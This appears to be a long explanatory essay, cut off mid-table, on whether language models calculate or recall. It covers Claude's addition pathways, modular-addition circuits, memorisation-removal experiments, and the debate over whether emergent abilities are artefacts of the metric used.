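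Critics soon pointed out problems with the tests. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. Alex Lawsen argued in a reply that models were running into output length limits, and that some explicitly stopped because the list was getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models solved the 15-disk version. Another puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one.

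These objections invalidate the hardest cases but not all of the results. A list of 1,023 moves fits within the models' 64,000-token limit, and accuracy had already collapsed at that length. One model solved the Tower of Hanoi with 31 moves but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had probably seen fewer examples of river crossings in training, which would fit the fragment account. The program isn't conclusive evidence either, because many textbooks print it and a model could recall it. The puzzles mainly showed that models in early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, especially less familiar ones.

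### Proofs that nobody had written

Results from autumn 2026 rule out the strongest version of the sceptical argument. On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with n. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, describes OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core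 algorithm without human input.

In November OpenAI released another disproof that passed Lean's check, as Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The disproved conjecture concerns how many edges one may have to follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another.

The systems can't have recalled these proofs, because nobody had found them before, and the computer checks leave no real doubt that they are correct. AI systems can therefore reach important new results by combining what they have learned. This meets the definition of reasoning used here by a wide margin. (The first result is also a reminder that widely used conjectures about computation can be false. The limit on transformers that answer without writing rests on a different one, which is still open.)

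A correct proof doesn't reveal how a system found it. Every step may be a familiar fragment and only the arrangement new, as in many human proofs. The system may have learned general strategies for choosing steps, or it may have tried an enormous number of combinations and kept the few that worked. To tell which, researchers would need records of the failed attempts and a way to trace the network's computation over a very long chain of thought. The tracing method that Anthropic used on the Dallas question is already slow for short prompts.

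## Arithmetic: recall, calculation and a stricter test of emergence

Researchers can trace how a network adds 36 and 59, though they can't yet trace how it finds a long proof. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a large model could have memorised the sum of every pair. It could also have learned a procedure, as children do when they memorise single-digit sums and then learn to carry. Either method gives 95, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model recalled it or calculated it.

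### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The tracing method that revealed Texas between Dallas and Austin also works on sums. Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and plotted how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums. They found two main pathways, which run side by side:

| Pathway | What it detects | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
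| Exact | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

Neither result is enough on its own, but together they give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart (85, 95, 105), so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to pick out the right one. Claude therefore doesn't need to carry a 1.

The exact pathway contains a small associative memory. Its key is a pair of final digits and its value is the final digit of the sum. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, 55 entries cover every case.

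A network needs some intermediate step like this because each unit adds up the contributions of its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose one unit responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, to signal that the sum is 5. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals would be high enough too, and the unit would respond to a pair that doesn't add up to 5. Units that respond only to particular pairs avoid this problem, and later units can then combine their outputs.

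Claude also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems, including in two cases where a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help. In a list of academic references, the entry helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same entry was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6.

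The model can also use the result in another calculation. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make 9 a more likely answer, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. Researchers do not yet know how the model identifies that a text requires addition, or which numbers to add.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method it had used. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about whether it calculates.

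### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture in four open models of 6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts of the models affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network then produce the answer at that position.

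Only about 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were necessary for good performance. Nikankin and colleagues treated each unit as a key-value memory whose key is a pattern in the numbers. One unit, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely as answers. Other units respond when a number is even or falls within some range. The researchers could assign 91% of the important units to rules of this kind.

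Each rule is too crude to give the answer on its own, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nichani and colleagues' attention-only design produced the answer "Paris" in the same way.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules also supported the right number. On the problems it got wrong, the rules that applied gave less support to the correct answer, even though slightly more rules applied than on the problems it got right.

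Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This seems right for the models tested, though the researchers chose the categories themselves. The models also read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and a model that read each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

The rules developed gradually. In Pythia, many of the final rules were already present at training step 23,000, the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and more appeared over the next 120,000 steps. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

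### Addition by rotation

A much smaller network learned something easier to recognise as an algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

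Addition on an ordinary clock works the same way, but modulo 12. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, which puts 7 at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. These are about (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. Two standard formulas then give the coordinates of the combined angle:

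cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network finds this answer by taking the dot product of (0, 1) with the point for each possible answer. 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2 degrees apart, and a wrong answer could score 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network avoids this by using five circles. Adding 1 turns the point by about 45, 112, 131, 134 and 166 degrees on the respective circles. If all five count equally, only the right answer gets the full score of 5, and the next number up scores about −2.

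Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that a weighted sum of the five scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one circle from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five circles reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was evidently noise.

A table of answers would need 12,769 entries, whereas the network needs the positions of 113 numbers on five circles and a single rule for combining any two of them. This goes beyond recall, because the network multiplies the coordinates of its two inputs to produce a point that depends on both. The last step still resembles an associative lookup, because the network compares that point with 113 stored ones and picks the best match.

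This is a case of grokking, but the method developed gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked it by measuring how well the network did with only the five circles, and how well it did without them. The network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes it relied more and more on rotation, while its loss on new sums barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the score on new sums rose sharply.

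Other networks learn different versions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks without attention use many more circles than one-layer transformers do, and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which components that happen to start out well placed come to dominate during training.

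Large language models may use circles too. A number's final digit is a position on a circle of ten, and Nikankin and colleagues cite a study that found such periodic features in pretrained models. They think these features are only part of a larger mixture. The small network probably found a cleaner method because it learned only one task, the task is naturally circular, and it was trained with strong weight decay.

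### Removing what few texts use

Another way to test whether arithmetic depends on memorisation is to remove a model's memorised text and see whether it can still calculate. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tried this with OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public.

They separated the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight changes slightly. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the input vectors and output gradients at each feed-forward matrix. The gradients show how changes in the output would affect the loss. They then found the main directions in each set. The outer product of one output direction and one input direction is a component of the matrix, and the product of the two directions' strengths estimates that component's average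 curvature.

Components used for memorised passages tend to have low average curvature because different passages depend on different components. Changing a weight that a memorised passage depends on can ruin the model's recall of it, but the average also includes all the texts that don't depend on that weight. For example, a component with a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.1. It ranks below a component with a curvature of 1 for every text, which has an average of 1.

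Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components from two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. They kept the components that together made up 60% of the total curvature. These are the model's scores afterwards, as a percentage of its original scores:

| Type of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
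| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The recitation tests used passages that the original model could continue word for word 99.9% of the time. After the edit, it could do this for 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. The quotations are the better test because the researchers had not used them to choose which layers to edit. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from about 2.95 to 3.13.

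The edit impaired arithmetic more than the reasoning around it. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

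The loss of accuracy also varied by type of fact. The model kept most of its accuracy on common types, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78% of it on one of the rarest, companies' chief executives.

Merullo and colleagues consider it possible that the model had memorised its arithmetic, but they also suggest that arithmetic may depend on precise machinery that little else uses. Such machinery would have low average curvature even if it were a perfect algorithm, because most text contains no sums. A rotation circuit inside a large language model could well be among the first things this method removed. The choice of layers 23 to 25 may also matter. They are in the upper half of the network, and in Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the units that produce arithmetic answers are in the upper half.

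The experiment therefore separates widely shared from specialised machinery better than it separates calculation from recall. It does show that a model can lose much of its memorised text and still do well on tests of logic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train smaller models that specialise in reasoning. That would fit the Engram results, where moving facts into a table seemed to free more of the network for other work.

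### Simpler internal variables

Krakauer and colleagues identify emergence by a new, shorter description of the whole. For a language model, they require evidence that the network has formed new, simpler internal variables and that these variables produce the skill in question. A new skill alone does not meet this standard, however suddenly it appears.

They list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

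- Adding more components leads to a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as in a phase transition.
- It forms compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic elements from which it can build up everything else.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network because language models, like brains and economies, absorb structure from a complicated environment. They call this "knowledge-in" and contrast it with "knowledge-out" emergence in physics, where simple parts following simple rules can produce complicated behaviour that nobody put there. If training text contains a great many sums, learning to add may be closer to being programmed than to emergence. But knowledge-in systems can still count as emergent, and one example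 Krakauer and colleagues give is associative memory of the kind Hopfield described.

The modular addition network fits this standard best. Five angles replace thousands of separate sums, and Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses them. The circles are both a compressed representation and a new set of basic elements. However, the network can only add modulo 113, so it doesn't meet the last condition.

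Claude's addition partly meets the standard. The approximate size and the final digit are simpler than the full pair of numbers, and changing them changes the answer in the expected way. Claude uses them in tables and references as well as in sums. But Krakauer and colleagues point to Anthropic's remark about the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and compare the mechanisms to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job in an absurdly complicated way.

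The bag of heuristics is harder to judge because the five conditions don't specify how much compression is enough. In Llama 3 8B, about 3,200 units do most of the computation for each operation. That is a lot for something as simple as addition, but a table of all additions with results up to 1,000 would need about 500,000 entries, so the model's method is still much more compact. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a similar case, OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had an internal representation of the board, but a later study described this as a bag of heuristics, so it may be less compact than it first seemed.

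The curvature experiment provides less direct evidence. It shows that some components are useful across many texts, but it doesn't identify the variables they compute.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is skill at a particular kind of task. A pocket calculator is extremely capable, but its abilities are not emergent because engineers designed its procedures. It is not intelligent either, because it can't identify an analogy between two procedures or adapt one to a new purpose.

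Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as solving a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas. Their example is the inverse-square law, under which a quantity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists can use it for gravity, electric forces, sound and light. A good mathematician may be poor at sums but can see that two apparently different problems are the same. Krakauer and colleagues add that people can often change how they approach a task after hearing one sentence, whereas a monkey needs long training. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best.

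That was a reasonable position in 2025, but the comparison with calculators now looks much weaker, because a calculator can't produce proofs like those of autumn 2026. These results don't settle whether AI systems are intelligent in this sense, because the definition requires efficiency as well as success, and we can't tell from the proofs how efficiently the systems found them. Claude's reuse of the entry for 6 and 9 is a small step towards flexibility, but Claude is applying the same operation to new material, not drawing an analogy between different operations.

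### The case for a broader definition

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that such abilities are emergent even if nobody finds a simpler description of them. Each artificial neuron does easy arithmetic that researchers understand completely, but the ability to recognise a cat belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron or layer. Havlík argues that because neurons interact nonlinearly, one can't work out the network's abilities from a description of its parts.

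Havlík draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence. A property is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the parts only by simulating the system step by step. Some cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, have such properties. For a neural network, the equivalent would be having to train it to find out what it can do. Havlík also cites the suddenness of grokking as evidence.

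On this view, explaining the mechanism doesn't make the ability any less emergent, because emergence is a natural process and doesn't have to be mysterious. Havlík points out that philosophers still dispute whether statistical mechanics, which describes the motion of molecules, fully accounts for the laws of thermodynamics, even though physicists know a great deal about both.

The modular addition network is a problem for the stronger part of this argument. Havlík says there is no satisfactory way to deduce how a network generalises from a detailed description of its neurons, but Nanda and colleagues did almost exactly that when they worked out the network's method from its weights and activations and confirmed it by altering the network. Their success doesn't rule out weak emergence, because they studied an already trained network. They say they have no general way to predict when such a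 change will happen during training.

Havlík's definition is also too broad. No single neuron can recite a historical quotation, so recitation would be just as emergent as addition by rotation. The definition may still be useful for describing how neural networks differ from hand-written programs. But unlike Krakauer and colleagues' standard, it can't distinguish a network that has memorised its answers from one that has found a compact way to calculate them.

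## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores and the objection that the metric creates them

Researchers called addition an emergent ability based only on test scores, several years before anyone traced how a large model adds. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

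A jump like this could mean that larger models form a new mechanism for adding, or that a mechanism small models already have gradually becomes reliable enough to get every digit right. Most of the argument about emergence since 2022 has been about how to distinguish these two explanations.

### The 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases from earlier work. Their main charts cover five model families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each point is a separate model, placed according to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. They counted a task as emergent if scores stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. The models saw a few solved examples in the prompt. Three of the cases are:

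| Test | Near chance | Well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 from 13 billion parameters, LaMDA from 68 billion |
| MMLU, exams in 57 subjects | models of about 10 billion or fewer | Chinchilla (70 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion), Gopher (280 billion) |
| Word in Context, on the meanings of words | GPT-3 (175 billion), Chinchilla (70 billion) | PaLM (540 billion) |

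GPT-3's developers had suggested that the model failed at Word in Context because of its architecture or training objective. PaLM succeeded without the changes they proposed, so in this case more scale was enough.

However, the charts have large gaps between model sizes. Gopher's score on MMLU rose from under 30% to 60% (guessing gives 25%). The Gopher family has no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the rise was sudden or spread over a 40-fold increase in size.

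Wei and colleagues also included techniques that help only large models. On mathematics problems, asking for a chain of thought worked better than asking for a direct answer only in models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse.

They claimed only that one can't foresee these abilities by extending the trend in smaller models' scores, not that an ability needs a fixed scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

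"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also found improvement before the jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, it measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the score. The loss fell steadily even among small LaMDA models whose scores were still at chance. The paper concluded that a score can hide progress, but that the falling loss didn't show when the score would rise.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

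Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into an explanation. They start by assuming that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for example as

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

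p = e^(−loss).

Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L.

If p, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 0.08 to 0.59. Accuracy on the whole answer increases more than sevenfold when p increases by half.

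A hypothetical family of models illustrates how this affects a chart. Each model is ten times the size of the previous one and has half its loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | All five tokens right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
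| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first model to the last, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs. Small tests sharpen this contrast. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions. A chart with only the second and last models would show a jump from 2% to 61%.

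Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. If a model always got an answer's tokens either all right or all wrong, the accuracy would equal p and the curve would not steepen at all. Real answers presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. A model gets a point if it gives the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

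The same reasoning applies to answers that depend on several lookups in a row. If the reliability of each of four lookups rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that all four work rises from 6% to 66%. Models whose recall improves gradually with size could therefore seem to acquire four-hop reasoning over a fairly narrow range of sizes, without gaining any new way of combining facts.

### Three tests of the explanation

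Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were adding two four-digit numbers and multiplying two two-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. Rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to correct an answer) made the improvement look smooth. With more questions, they also found that even the smallest models beat chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

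In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not persuaded. They point out that the chart for the larger set of questions has a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This is true, but the formula also predicts a steep rise in exact answers, so the steepness doesn't count against it. Their more serious complaint is that the match between the formula and the data was judged only by eye. There are four models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, so many curves would fit.

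For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked through published BIG-Bench results and found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This share would be weaker evidence that the metrics create the jumps if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

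Berti and colleagues object that the search used too high a threshold. It divided the total rise in a model family's scores by the typical change from one model to the next, and they say it required a result above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. They also count only three tasks on which using the Brier score removed a jump.

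In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no abrupt improvements. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted how many photographs had an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size. They got a similar effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only if the model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

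This proves that a metric can create a jump where the underlying change is smooth, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and that language models may still have real ones. They also warn that some curves may look abrupt by chance, because BIG-Bench has some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, which make about 88,000 combinations.

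### Whole answers and partial credit

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Berti and colleagues give an example of how arbitrary scoring by edit distance can be. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000, but because only one digit is wrong, its answer has the smallest edit distance a wrong answer can have.

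There are good reasons to keep reporting exact answers, but they don't explain why the scores jump. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when that height nears one metre. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the athlete has to clear a hurdle.

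Barak still thinks that not all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially in reasoning, need every step to be right, and people often don't know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. An addition problem can be divided into the digits of its answer, but nobody knows how many steps it takes to prove an unproved theorem or how likely a model is to get each one right, so there are no values of L and p to put into the formula.

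### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had already tried metrics with partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks in 2022 and still found jumps. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores on metrics with partial credit can also change abruptly. One of the metrics, BLEU, checks an answer for runs of one, two, three and four tokens that match a reference answer, then combines the results by multiplication, so an answer with no matching run of four gets zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a similar metric called ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

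A bend in the loss is harder to attribute to the metric, since the objection assumes that the loss changes smoothly. Wei's post shows such a bend for a task that involves transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. The loss on the correct answers bends at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply.

Berti and colleagues describe a clearer case that concerns memory directly. In 2025 Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small share of made-up biographies. How much the models learned from the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture. Both changes were visible in the loss on text kept out of training. Nichani and colleagues found no such threshold, with storage growing in proportion to size, but their models had nothing else to learn. Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for limited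 capacity, which goes first to whatever lowers the loss most.

Other kinds of experiments give similar evidence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps on MMLU that persist under the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that repeated training runs split into two groups even on a continuous measure.

Wei's post also describes tasks on which scores get worse over several model sizes before they suddenly improve. The formula p^L can't produce this dip if p rises steadily, because p^L rises whenever p does. Something else must cause the dip, though not necessarily a new mechanism inside the model.

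### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Wei says that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let people predict the abrupt one, but that he had seen no good evidence of this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Li argues that the abilities are still unpredictable because Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly.

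In principle, the formula could forecast scores. Someone with only the first three rows of the invented table could see that the loss halves each time, continue the pattern, and calculate that the next two models will score 37% and 61%. But this works only because the loss follows a simple rule, the length of the answer is known, and the errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the idea to models that already existed.

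Schaeffer took up the problem again with a larger group. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write next.
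2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the options on offer.
4. Give a point if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, they then measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. Converting the logarithm into a probability did not change the ranking of the models. After the third step, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final marks followed compute even less closely.

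The third step makes the score harder to predict because it brings in the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. Its answer is right if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. To predict the score, we also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

As models grow, the right and the wrong options both tend to become more probable, presumably because the model gets better at recognising what a plausible answer looks like. An invented question with two options shows what can happen:

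| Model | Right option | Wrong option | Right option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.002 | 33% | 0 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.03 | 25% | 0 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 1 |

The right option becomes ten times as probable at every step, yet its share first falls and then more than doubles. This is one way to get a dip before a rise. Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2022 on three tasks, where the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separated at about the scale where accuracy went up.

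For a given probability of the right option, the total probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude. This variation does not cancel out over many questions, because the score on each question depends on whether any wrong option is more probable than the right one.

The 2023 paper recommended the Brier score as a metric that makes progress smooth and predictable. But in 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score is hardly more predictable than the probability share it comes from, because it also depends on the wrong options. A metric can therefore be continuous and still be hard to forecast. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether this would work.

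### In-context learning and instruction tuning

In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that most emergent abilities come from in-context learning and are not separate new abilities. In their view, larger models do perform better on these tasks, because they get better at using the examples in a prompt, which raises their scores on many tasks at once. Instruction tuning would then make them better at following instructions.

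Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon models on 22 tasks and tried to separate the effects of examples in the prompt, instruction tuning and chains of thought. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all tasks except Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of grammar more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves performance without giving a model genuine reasoning.

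Later work partly supports them. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with their base models, which had only pretraining. It finds that both are limited to a similar range of tasks, and suggests that the pretraining data may set the limits.

However, Wei and colleagues defined most of their emergent abilities by tests with examples in the prompt, so finding that the abilities disappear without examples doesn't contradict their claims. It suggests that many entries on their list may be one ability measured in different ways. A model may also fail without examples because it can't tell what kind of answer is expected, even if it could do the task.

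*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* calls the exact mechanism of in-context learning an open question. In-context learning includes copying, recognising a task from its examples and combining new definitions, and experiments on attention heads suggest that these depend on different mechanisms. If in-context learning is itself a way of combining information stored in the model with information in the prompt, then attributing apparent reasoning to in-context learning doesn't rule out that the model is reasoning.

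Berti and colleagues mainly object that the models Lu and colleagues tested are out of date. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on GSM8K, and the proofs of autumn 2026 also support this objection. But these results are little help in judging Lu and colleagues' experiment, because the newer systems write long chains of thought and were trained with reinforcement learning, while most models of 2023 had neither feature.

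### Where the dispute stands

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Berti and colleagues reach much the same view in another recent survey.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed public leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed continuously with model size on all twelve, without sharp jumps, and declined among the largest models on some of the harder benchmarks. Sun and Wang call this pattern gradual emergence.

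But pooling so many models could hide real jumps. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. If hundreds of families each jumped at a different size, their average would rise gradually. The study is therefore better evidence that size alone is a poor guide to when an ability appears than that no family improves abruptly.

The surveys now treat the shape of the curve as secondary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues adopt the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, under which neither a smooth curve nor a sharp one shows whether an ability is emergent. In the modular addition network, for instance, the circles formed well before the score on new sums jumped. Researchers have examined few of the 137 abilities on Wei's list as closely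 as that network.

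## The same model trained from different random starting points

Most charts of ability against model size show one training run per size. Each run starts from random parameters and processes the training text in a random order, and the result can depend on both. A number called the seed usually fixes these random choices. If a small model fails a test and a larger one passes, the larger one may have crossed a size threshold, or it may have happened to get better starting parameters or a better text order.

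In an invented example, a training run that learns a skill scores 90%, a run that doesn't scores 5%, and the chance of learning the skill rises steadily with model size.

| Size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
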